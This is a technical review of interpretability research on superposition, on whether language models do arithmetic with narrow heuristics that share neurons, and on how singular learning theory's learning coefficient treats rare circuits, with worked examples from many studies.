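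Dense circuits make it harder to say what counts as a separate heuristic. The 4,950 ANDs are separate outputs, but no neuron belongs to one of them more than to the others in any simple way, so a researcher looking for a small set of neurons that carries out one rule would not find it.

The experiment also restricted the number of neurons but not the number of parameters. The readout had about 10 million weights, so the result does not test the limit on parameters from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Most of what the network learned was in the readout. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, its weights formed a similar pattern to when both layers were trained, and training the first layer improved the loss by only a constant factor. Shi and colleagues caution that decoding a result from a layer does not establish that the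 rest of the network uses it.

### Recognizing famous names

Training can also save neurons without superposition. In one experiment, researchers built a network by hand to decide whether a first name and a last name belonged to the same athlete, using the names of eight famous athletes. They then trained a network of the same size on the same task.

The handmade network had six neurons. Each neuron covered four athletes and was active only when the first and last names both belonged to athletes in that group. Each athlete activated three neurons, and the network accepted a name only if three were active. It accepted "Peyton Manning", which activated three, and rejected "Peyton Ruth", which activated two. In this design, the number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so 64 athletes need 12 neurons.

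The trained network used some neurons in this way, but it also used a method the researchers had not expected. It gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. For example, "Babe" could be +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" could be +2 and "Manning" −2. The scores for a correct name add up to zero, while those for a wrong name leave a remainder, which activates one of two neurons that count against it.

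These two neurons can handle any number of athletes, provided that no first or last name appears twice. The weights still have to store a different score for each athlete, which takes about 10 bits per score for a thousand athletes. The method also discards the athlete's identity, because every correct name gives the same total of zero. A later layer therefore could not get Peyton Manning's sport from these neurons.

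Training a network with only two neurons reliably found this solution if the researchers started the scores at negative values. Otherwise, training needed extra help to avoid getting stuck. Once the network had reached the solution, further training could restore it even after the researchers changed every weight by about 10%. A solution can therefore be small, accurate and stable without being easy for gradient descent to find.

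### Why one layer is easier

The trained networks in these experiments had only one layer of neurons, so they avoided the noise from inactive circuits, which appears only from the second layer on. Training also scored their outputs immediately, so small errors could not build up.

The network trained on the fourth power of the error illustrates the difference. Its outputs were only about 81% of the correct size. This reduced the false signals for inactive features, which lowered the overall loss despite a slight error on the active ones. But after five such layers in a row, only about 35% of the signal would remain, and scaling it back up would also enlarge the false signals.

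A deep network therefore needs a way to strengthen true signals while removing false ones. Error-correction layers can do this for features that are either present or absent by rounding their values. Correcting a continuous quantity, such as the direction of an arrow, is harder. A small error looks just like a slightly different direction, so there is no fixed set of values to round to.

Most of the toy tasks also supply each feature separately, whereas the later layers of a network with superposition have to read features that already overlap. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* tests this by squeezing the 100 features into 50 dimensions before they reach the neurons. This made the errors less even across features, raising their spread from 3% of the average error to 20%, still far below the 100% of the network that ignored half the functions. A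 network ten times larger, with 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, had a spread of 6%. The researchers did not check whether these networks used the same method, and they left open whether that method persists in networks with several layers.

### Sorting, reversal and sparsity

All of these ways of sharing neurons depend on sparsity, and some tasks have little of it. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of how much superposition a layer contains. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list, where each direction is a candidate feature. They then calculate each feature's share of the total activity and the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly the activity is spread. This gives an effective number of features. If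 100 features have equal shares, the effective number is 100, which in a layer of 50 neurons is two per neuron. More than one effective feature per neuron indicates superposition.

In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting or reversing a sequence, had at most about one effective feature per neuron, even when the researchers compressed the networks. Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because the inputs aren't sparse. To reverse a sequence, for example, a network must track every item in it, so few of its features are ever inactive.

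The measure also fell sharply during grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns a rule that works on new ones. The drop came just as the network began to generalize, which fits the idea that it had replaced many special-purpose features with fewer general ones.

These results suggest that superposition reduces the number of neurons needed for rarely used heuristics more than for an algorithm that runs on every input. A route planner's search procedure would use its neurons on every trip, while the rule about the iron bridge would leave its neurons free on most trips. But the researchers compared different tasks, not a bag of heuristics and an algorithm for the same task, so sparsity may explain the whole difference.

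The measure also gives little weight to rare features. Suppose a layer has 50 features that are always active and 1,000 that are each active on one input in a thousand, all equally strong when active. The rare features account for about a fiftieth of the total activity, and the effective number of features is about 58. A layer of 60 neurons would appear to have no superposition, even though it represented 1,050 features. A large collection of rare heuristics could therefore have little effect on the measure.

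### Signs of error correction in language models

Researchers do not know a language model's true features, so they cannot count the functions it computes and compare that total with the number of neurons. They can instead look for error correction, which Hänni and colleagues' construction requires.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters remove interference between features. A network that does this should respond more strongly to a change along a real feature's direction than to a change of the same size that mixes several features. The researchers altered the activations in an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small changes had little effect in any direction, while larger ones had a clear effect.

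To find directions that probably correspond to features, the researchers compared pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", then averaged the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs. They used the same method to find directions for concepts like wealth, sentiment and various languages. Then they measured how large a change had to be to break through along each of two directions and along mixtures of the two.

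An exponent summarizes each comparison. A value of 2 means that, after allowing for the model's sensitivity to each direction, a mixture breaks through at the same size as a pure change. A higher value means that the mixture must be larger to break through. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the median was 2.3 over 318 pairs of directions. The value was about 2 for random directions and for directions built the same way from unrelated texts. The other five models gave similar results.

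The effect is small. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a pure change to trigger a response. The maximum is 41%, for a model that responds only when a single feature crosses a threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the real effect is probably larger because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions. It fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when the directions were off by about as much as might be expected in a language model, assuming the candidate directions there are reasonably good.

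The models may instead have learned a general resistance to small disturbances, or they may pull unusual activations back towards the normal range without treating features as fixed directions. In preliminary tests, the researchers found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. Even if the models do correct errors, they might only be protecting stored features, not computing more functions than they have neurons.

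### Memorized facts

Memorization is a more direct reason to expect computation in superposition. To recall a fact about Michael Jordan rather than Michael Phelps, a language model has to detect a first name and a last name together, which is a logical AND. A model that has memorized more of these combinations than it has neurons might have to compute their ANDs in superposition.

In a simple version of this task, one-layer networks memorize a label for each of many two-word sequences. The number of facts that trained networks could recall with 90% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. Hand-coded networks scaled the same way but stored fewer facts for their size. This scaling agrees with the theory's limit, which depends on the number of parameters rather than neurons.

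Counting facts may still overstate the number of circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so one circuit could serve both. The rotation network paper suggests that language models save a great deal of space this way, using a fairly small set of general circuits for what look like many separate abilities. It also notes that looking up a fact may take fewer layers than the rotations did, so errors would grow less.

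One of them reported very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, into independent pieces. Each piece reads from one direction and writes to one direction, which is about the simplest operation a layer can perform. Layers rarely seemed to have more pieces than neurons, far below the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. The researcher expected much wider models to have more circuits per neuron.

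## Do language models contain many narrow heuristics that share neurons?

Superposition reduces the number of neurons a bag of heuristics needs only if the heuristics are numerous, narrow, rarely active and packed into the same neurons. Arithmetic is a good test of this because researchers know exactly which problems a rule such as "the answer is even" should cover. Language models contain many simple rules about numbers, but the neurons that implement them often do the same job in several tasks, so the rules are less narrow than the argument requires.

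### Rules for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. They gave four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) problems such as "226 − 68 =" to find out whether the models had learned a general method, like the column addition that children learn, or had memorized the answers.

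The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find which parts of the model mattered. For example, they could replace a component's activation during "226 − 68 =" with its activation during "21 + 17 =". If the model then became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component mattered. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copied the two numbers and the operation to the end of the problem. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers left only these parts of Llama3-8B working normally and fixed everything else at its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favored the correct answer.

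Patching individual neurons then showed that 200 per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of this performance. This amounts to 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. Many of them activated in patterns that a person could recognize. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the model's score for those answers. Others responded to numbers with a certain digit or a certain remainder after division.

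A program compared each neuron with a list of candidate rules. If a rule covered 1,000 problems, the program found the 1,000 problems to which the neuron responded most and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. This test is much stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. A neuron that responded at random would overlap by about 10% with a rule that covers a tenth of the problems, but by about 50% with the rule "the first number is even", which covers half.

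Removing neurons gave stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest stage of training the researchers examined.

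These experiments show that the rules matter, but they give little evidence of how well the heuristics cover arithmetic as a whole, because they mostly used problems the models had already solved. Llama3-8B solved 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions, while Pythia-6.9B solved only 30% and 4%. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the matching neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong.

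*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It uses circuit tracing, which follows how features influence each other on the way to an answer. One part of the addition circuit estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out the last digit using features that act like entries in a lookup table. For example, one feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Each entry covers only one pair of last digits, but a full table of 100 entries would give the last digit of any sum, so a collection of narrow rules can form part of a general method.

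### One adder for several tasks

The rules would also be narrow if the model had a separate set for each question format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama-3 models by posing the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately, then selected those common to all three formats.

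For addition and subtraction, the later layers performed almost as well with only these shared neurons as with all their neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication.

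The transfer result may overstate how similar the computations are. Some of the copied activations came from layers where the answer was already readable, so the copying may have transferred the answer itself. The neurons' importance was also more consistent across formats than the rules they matched. In Llama-3-8B, only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, although the partial overlap was well above chance.

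Sharing also occurs between different kinds of problem, not just between different ways of writing the same sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Copying this intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem tended to make the model answer 14.

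In one layer, 28 neurons do much of this addition, and the model uses them for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that work out the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 6 + 8, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. The groups for 20, 50 and 100 help to distinguish 14 from other numbers with those three remainders, such as 24.

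It can be hard to say what counts as a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues classify a neuron that responds to even answers as following a simple rule, while Feucht and colleagues describe a very similar neuron as carrying out one step of an addition algorithm. Both descriptions can be right, because a rule about remainders, such as whether the answer is even, is of little use alone but can identify the exact answer when combined with the others.

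The model is less general when it converts the sum back into a month. When it answered questions like "twenty months after October" incorrectly, the internal sum was still correct in 63% of tests. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36% of all questions with sums up to 96. A general adder can therefore feed into a much narrower step, and someone who looked only at the model's mistakes could not tell that it has a general part.

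Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the model reuses its adder because having a limited number of parameters pushes training toward one mechanism for related tasks. If so, superposition would not remove this pressure, because it saves neurons but not the parameters each separate rule needs. The evidence for the adder is incomplete. To change the model's answers by adjusting the remainders directly, the researchers had to make these signals about ten times stronger than normal.

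### How many rules are active at once?

A model's arithmetic rules are inactive most of the time because most text contains no arithmetic. But interference depends on how many rules are active together, and one problem can activate many. For example, the rule for problems with an even first number applies to about half of all problems.

The formula for combining circuits suggests that sharing neurons stops helping once the number of active circuits reaches about the square root of the number that would fit without sharing. Llama3-8B has about 14,000 neurons per layer, so for rules that are each one neuron wide, the limit is about 120. The arithmetic circuit has 200 important neurons per layer for each operation. Superposition could still save neurons if a typical problem activates a few dozen of these, but not if it activates most of them.

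A network could avoid this problem by keeping arithmetic rules separate and letting them share neurons with unrelated rules, such as those for French grammar. The 28 addition neurons partly fit this picture, because the groups for different remainders write their results in directions at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in toy models for features that often occur together. But Naganna and colleagues report that in earlier studies, removing arithmetic neurons did little harm to many other abilities. This is evidence against heavy sharing with unrelated rules, but it isn't decisive, because if each of those rules is spread over many neurons, losing a few may do little damage.

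The best evidence on sparsity comes from a whole model rather than a single task. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model with 67 million parameters into the same kind of simple pieces as in the GPT-2 Small experiment. They trained the pieces to add up to the original weights, and so that any combination of pieces an input did not need could be removed. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) at each position in the text.

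Superposition requires this kind of sparsity, but the number of pieces doesn't show that they overlap. Each of the model's 24 weight matrices can hold 768 pieces without overlap, or 18,432 in all, nearly twice the number found. On average, then, the pieces had enough room without superposition.

The count could be too low for two reasons. First, the method can merge circuits that share neurons. In some decompositions, a single piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. The researchers used a penalty that favors splitting such pieces, but it may not separate all of them. Second, the pieces reproduced the model imperfectly. When the model ran on only the pieces it supposedly needed for each input, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some of the lost performance might have depended on many rare rules that the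 pieces failed to capture.

### Shared neurons without superposition

Two tasks can share a neuron because it does the same job in both. This is reuse, and it makes the network more general. Superposition would instead let the neuron do unrelated jobs. The arithmetic studies offer good evidence of reuse but little direct evidence of superposition.

For example, Nikankin and colleagues listed the most important neurons for each arithmetic operation. For an average pair of operations, 54% of the neurons on either list were on both. Random lists of the same length would have less than 1% in common. The overlap could be a sign of packing, but it could also occur because the same heuristic is useful for both operations. A neuron that detects whether the first number ends in 2, for instance, is useful for both addition and multiplication.

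Individual neurons also match several rules. In Llama-3-8B, the shared addition neurons studied by Naganna and colleagues matched roughly four rules each, but some of these rules describe the same behavior. One neuron in the original study mainly promotes answers from 250 to 259. It matched rules for answers between 240 and 270, answers between 250 and 300, and answers with a 5 in the tens place. All three rules reflect the same preference, so counting them overstates the number of heuristics in this neuron.

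A neuron can respond to two separate quantities because the calculation requires it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a network with four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers. It approximates the square of their sum and the square of their difference, then subtracts one from the other. Its neurons therefore respond to both numbers, even though the network has enough neurons to represent each number separately.

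Narrow skills can also share neurons when a network has more than it needs. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to check whether certain sets of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned two families of these tasks, each with three simple tasks and one harder task that combined them. The researchers then tried to delete one of the harder tasks and keep the other by removing the neurons that mattered least to the one they wanted to keep.

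This often failed to separate the skills. Even after the researchers had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining on the first task alone often brought back some ability at the second. The amount of mixing depended on the random starting weights. The researchers then trained the networks further on the first task, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. After that, they could remove more neurons without losing the first skill, and the second did not come back. The first skill therefore fitted into fewer neurons than the network had originally used for it, so the two skills had not mixed because of a shortage of neurons.

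The same experiments suggest that skills are not always independent. None of 40 networks learned a harder combined task when trained on it alone, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included the four simple tasks it was built from. Michaud and colleagues think the networks probably reused their solutions to the simple tasks. Skills that build on each other are active together, so they are poor candidates for sharing neurons through superposition.

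### Is everything a heuristic?

A broader claim is that language models consist almost entirely of heuristics, or that they are like huge lookup tables whose entries are circuits with only a few steps. One reason to believe this is that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before producing each word fragment. This favors circuits that have few steps and run in parallel. But if each entry is an independent circuit, the table cannot have more entries than the network has parameters.

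Circuits that each perform only a few steps could still combine into a general system. A model that reasons in writing can use the output of one circuit as the input to the next to carry out a long procedure, possibly including a search. Similarly, each logic gate in a computer chip follows a trivial rule, yet the chip can run a chess program that searches millions of positions.

The main weakness of the claim is that "heuristic" may be too loose a term for any evidence to count against it. Any computation looks like a collection of heuristics if the pieces are small enough and can combine in any way. The claim is testable only if it limits what counts as a heuristic, for example by capping how many inputs one can cover or how many tasks it can serve. If a heuristic could serve only one task, the 28 neurons that add numbers, months, weekdays and hours would not qualify.

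Defining the competing explanations without reference to the model's neurons can make the idea more precise. For comparisons between quantities with units, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines both the heuristics and the exact method from the structure of the task, then tests which better predicts the model's answers. The heuristics predicted the answers better, but the paper notes that the model might still compute some answers exactly, and that both methods could exist in the same network.

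Michaud and colleagues suggest testing whole models by trying to build specialists from them. If a model's broad ability comes from many task-specific circuits, engineers should be able to build a strong specialist by transferring only the relevant ones. A specialist as capable as the general model may be hard to build if that ability comes from a single unified algorithm. They removed neurons from Llama-3.2-1B and retrained the smaller model on Python code, which took less data than training a new model of the same size to the same standard. But removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the experiment did not identify a separate set of Python circuits to transfer.

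## Does superposition make a bag of heuristics more degenerate?

Superposition probably doesn't make a bag of heuristics more degenerate. In singular learning theory, a rarely used heuristic carries a smaller complexity penalty than a common one, but this reduction depends on how many training examples use the heuristic, not on whether it shares neurons with others. Sharing neurons may even make a solution less degenerate, because it uses up weights that could otherwise vary freely. The main possible exception is error correction, which networks with many circuits in superposition need and which can also make them less sensitive to changes in their weights.

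### The free energy formula

The idealized learner in singular learning theory spreads probability over all of a network's parameter settings. To compare two kinds of solution, one marks out a region of parameter space around each and adds up the probability inside. A region's free energy is minus the natural logarithm of this total, apart from a constant that is the same for every region. The region with the lowest free energy is therefore the most probable. Using a result by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, approximate the free energy as

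F ≈ nL + λ ln n

plus smaller terms. Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss of the best solution in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient of that solution. The first term is the total loss on the data. The second is a penalty on solutions that work only at precise parameter settings.

If two solutions fit the data equally well, the first terms cancel and the solution with the lower coefficient is more probable. The odds in its favor are roughly n raised to the power of the difference in coefficients. With a million examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one, and a difference of 2 gives a trillion to one.

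With enough data, the solution that fits better has the lower free energy, no matter how high its coefficient, because the total loss grows in proportion to n while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of n. With less data, a worse-fitting but more degenerate solution can have the lower free energy. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) calls such solutions "siren minima" and suggests that they may explain why a search for a correct program gets stuck.

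The number of neurons does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the outcome only by changing which losses and coefficients are possible in a network.

The learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of acceptable parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss gets tighter. Suppose moving one parameter a distance w from its best value raises the loss by w². The parameter must stay within 0.1 of its best value to keep the increase below 0.01, and within 0.01 to keep it below 0.0001. The allowed range shrinks as the tolerance to the power ½, and the parameter adds this exponent to the coefficient. If the loss rises as w⁴ instead, the parameter can move by 0.1 even at the tighter tolerance and adds only ¼, while a parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

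In a regular statistical model, every parameter behaves in the first way, so a model with d parameters has a coefficient of d/2. Neural networks are not regular, and their coefficients can be much lower.

### The cost of a sixth feature

Chen and colleagues calculated exact coefficients for a very small case of superposition. Their network compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, with only one feature active at a time. It has two weights and one constant for each feature, for a total of 18 parameters. The best solutions are regular polygons, in which each corner is the direction of a stored feature.

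The hexagon stores all six features. Rotating it leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 independent directions of change affect the loss, and the coefficient is 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon stores five features, and the three parameters for the sixth can vary within limits without changing the loss. This leaves 14 directions that affect the loss, so the coefficient is 7.

Storing the sixth feature therefore adds 1.5 to the coefficient, or ½ for each of its three parameters. Sharing two dimensions with five other features does not reduce this increase. With enough data, the hexagon is still the better solution, because its loss is 0.048 and the pentagon's is 0.069. The formula predicts that the idealized learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. In samples drawn from this learner's distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700.

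Another of their solutions shows that changing an unused weight can still raise the loss. It also stores five features, but for the sixth it always outputs 1/12, that feature's average value. Its loss is 0.062, a little lower than the ordinary pentagon's, but its coefficient is 8.5, the same as the hexagon's. In the ordinary pentagon, a negative constant keeps the sixth output's ReLU switched off, so small changes to the weights leading into it have no effect. When the network outputs 1/12, the ReLU is on, so any change to those weights adds an error.

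The formula is less successful at predicting the timing of changes during training. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 toy models of superposition to test whether the drop in free energy between two arrangements predicts how long the transition takes. The result was inconclusive because the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect transitions. This does not count against the calculated coefficients, since the formula describes only how probable each arrangement is, not how a network moves between them.

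### Three sources of freedom

Bushnaq and colleagues calculated how much a network's weights can change without affecting its output, given different internal structures. Suppose two neighboring layers have 1,000 neurons each, and the first layer's activations vary in only 900 independent directions. The other 100 directions carry no signal, so the 1,000 weights applied to each of them are free to change, which makes 100,000 free weights in all.

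If some directions in the second layer have no effect on the final output, the weights that write to them may also be free. Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious about this source of degeneracy, because a weight that has no effect when changed slightly can still affect the output when changed more.

The third source of degeneracy is neurons that switch on and off on the same inputs. When these neurons are on, the group acts as a single linear step, so the network can mix the signals within the group and unmix them in the next layer without changing its output. Ten synchronized neurons therefore have up to a hundred free directions, compared with ten for separate neurons, one for rescaling each neuron.

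Bushnaq and colleagues showed that a network with silent directions or synchronized neurons can be rewritten so that some variables in neighboring layers no longer interact, while its outputs on the training data stay the same. Each free direction removes at least one interaction. A very degenerate network should therefore look sparsely connected when rewritten this way, and researchers can look for that sparsity.

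They also argued that networks made of separate modules should be especially degenerate. Free directions can interfere with each other. If the loss is w₁² × w₂², for instance, either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero, but moving both away from zero raises the loss. The pair adds ½ to the coefficient, even though each parameter looks free when considered alone. Parameters in modules that do not interact cannot interfere in this way, so each module keeps all the freedom it would have by itself. Connections between modules reduce this freedom, and stronger connections reduce it more. A connection that is weak enough compared with the loss tolerance has no effect.

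This seems to favor a bag of heuristics, since a rule about the stadium and a rule about the station could be two unconnected modules. But Bushnaq and colleagues kept the weights between modules fixed in their analysis. They acknowledge that they do not know how much freedom those weights add, so they cannot conclude that modular networks have lower coefficients overall.

### What happens to the idle weights

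Superposition uses the weights between modules. When 512 circuits have separate neurons in a layer of 4,096, all but 32,768 of the layer's 16.8 million weights are idle, and many of the idle weights could be free. As in the pentagon, a small change to a weight from a neuron in the stadium rule to a neuron in the station rule has no effect if the station neuron is well below its threshold whenever the stadium rule is active. If all the idle weights were free, the layer's coefficient would be at most 16,384 (half of 32,768), or 32 per circuit.

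With shared neurons, specifying the theoretical maximum of 16,384 circuits takes about a million numbers. If none of these numbers is redundant, the coefficient is at least half a million, or 32 per circuit. So even at this maximum, the coefficient per circuit is no lower than when each circuit had its own neurons.

The true coefficient could be much higher. When many circuits share a neuron, changing almost any of its weights disturbs at least one of them, so weights that used to be idle can no longer vary freely. If all 16.8 million weights mattered fully, the coefficient would be about 8.4 million, or 512 per circuit. The true value probably lies between these two estimates, because each circuit averages over several copies of its neurons and so is not very sensitive to any single weight. This is only a counting argument, and Chen and colleagues' network is too small to test it.

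Superposition also reduces the other kinds of degeneracy. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions tends to have no unused directions, because the features span the whole space. Neurons that take part in many different circuits are also unlikely to switch on and off together.

A commenter on Apollo Research's summary of this work noticed the same tension. The commenter wrote that it is logically possible for a network to have both crowded activations and plenty of freedom in its weights, but that its relationship to its data would have to be "quite special (and potentially fragile)." Sparsity may be part of that relationship. If a feature is very rare, its direction is rarely active, so the weights that read from it can change with little effect on the loss.

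### A test on language models

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing degeneracy reveals sparse interactions in trained networks in *The Local Interaction Basis*. Their method first drops directions in which a layer's activations barely vary. It then rotates the remaining directions to line up with those that most affect the next layer, and drops any that have no effect. Finally, it graphs how strongly each direction in one layer influences each direction in the next. They compared this with principal component analysis, a standard method that uses only how much the activations vary.

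The method worked fairly well on small networks. In a network that classified images, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also put nearly all the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles into one direction per layer, while the standard method spread it over several. In networks that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), the method only sometimes separated the parts of the algorithm into different modules.

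It helped much less on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the interactions between neighboring layers before the loss rose by 0.1, but they could remove almost as many with the standard method. The new directions were no easier to interpret, and Apollo Research reported finding no modules. In TinyStories-1M, a model with about a million parameters, the interactions were somewhat sparser than with the standard method.

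The result doesn't settle whether language models are modular, because the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The researchers chose this assumption to start with the simplest version of the theory. If the models' features are in superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so the method can't separate them all. The result is therefore to be expected whether language models have many modules in superposition or few modules of any kind.

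### The cost of a rarely used circuit

Most rules in a large bag of heuristics apply to few inputs, and this does reduce the information needed to specify each one. Suppose a circuit has k parameters and is active on a fraction p of n training examples. Only those pn examples constrain its parameters. In a regular model, they determine each parameter to within about 1/√(pn), and specifying a number that precisely takes about ½ ln(pn) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Specifying the whole circuit therefore takes about (k/2) ln(pn) nats. The circuit lowers the total training loss by pn times the amount it lowers the loss each time it is active.

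Suppose the route planner trains on a million trips, and one of its rules has 128 parameters. Whenever the rule applies, it lowers the loss by 1 nat, making the network about 2.7 times as likely to give the right directions. The table shows how the rule's penalty and benefit depend on how often it applies.

| How often the rule applies | Number of uses | Cost in nats | Benefit in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
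| Every trip | 1,000,000 | 884 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 1,000 | 442 | 1,000 |
| 1 trip in 2,600 | About 380 | 380 | 380 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | 100 | 295 | 100 |

A rule for one trip in a thousand carries half the penalty of a rule for every trip, but provides only a thousandth of the benefit. As rules get rarer, their benefit falls much faster than their penalty. The idealized learner would favor leaving out a rule used fewer than about 380 times. Comparing the total penalty for many worthwhile rules with the penalty for one general mechanism requires a separate calculation.

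This calculation doesn't depend on how many neurons the rules share. A rule that applies to a thousand trips has a penalty of 442 nats whether it has eight neurons to itself or shares them with thirty other rules. A rule's penalty is small only if the rule is rarely active, and rules can share neurons only if they are rarely active together. Because both depend on sparsity, it is easy to mistakenly credit superposition with the smaller penalty. Superposition still matters, because without it the network might have no room for the rule. But if interference has any effect on this tradeoff, it makes the rule less worthwhile. If it reduces the benefit by a tenth, for example, the rule needs about 430 uses instead of 380 for its benefit to outweigh its penalty.

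This calculation is only an illustration. It treats each circuit as a regular model, although a real circuit may have redundant parameters. If only half of the 128 parameters mattered, the break-even point would fall to about 160 uses. It also leaves out constant terms, which depend on how strongly each parameter affects the output and how widely it could vary before training. These terms matter most when there are few examples.

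It is least reliable in the last row, where the rule has more parameters than uses. As *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* explains, an example with a single-number output can remove at most one direction of freedom, so 100 such examples leave at least 28 of the 128 directions in parameter space free. The figure of 295 nats may therefore be too high. The same source also reports early experiments on networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, in which neither the number of free directions nor the complexity of the circuit predicted well which solution training would find. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on counts of free directions.

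Strictly speaking, a circuit's rarity doesn't lower the learning coefficient. The penalty (k/2) ln(pn) equals (k/2) ln n minus (k/2) ln(1/p). The learning coefficient is the number in front of ln n, so it is k/2 however rare the circuit is. Rarity reduces the penalty by a fixed amount, (k/2) ln(1/p), which matters less as the dataset grows.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest capturing effects like this by measuring the coefficient at a chosen loss tolerance instead of letting the tolerance shrink to zero. Suppose moving a parameter a distance w from its best value raises the loss by w² on the inputs that use it. To keep the average loss from rising by more than 0.0001, the parameter can move by at most 0.01 if every input uses it, but by as much as 10 if only one input in a million does. At this tolerance, the parameters of a very rare circuit look barely constrained. They look fully constrained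 only once the tolerance is small enough for the rare inputs to matter. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to choose the tolerance is an open problem, and the choice affects how degenerate a bag of rare heuristics appears.

### Measuring the coefficient in larger networks

The coefficient of a large language model can't be calculated exactly, but it can be estimated. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for doing this and applied it to image models, transformer language models and simpler networks with up to 100 million parameters. The method makes many small random changes to a trained network's parameters, with a restoring force that keeps them close to their original values, and records the average rise in the loss. Each fully constrained parameter adds the same amount to this rise and free parameters add nothing, so the rise can be used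 to estimate the coefficient.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected the coefficient to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They considered a sender who transmits a dataset by first describing a model of the data and then encoding the data using that model. They proved that a code exists that describes the model in about λ ln n nats, the same as the penalty in the free energy formula. For a regular model with d parameters, this becomes (d/2) ln n, the expression used in the calculation for rare circuits.

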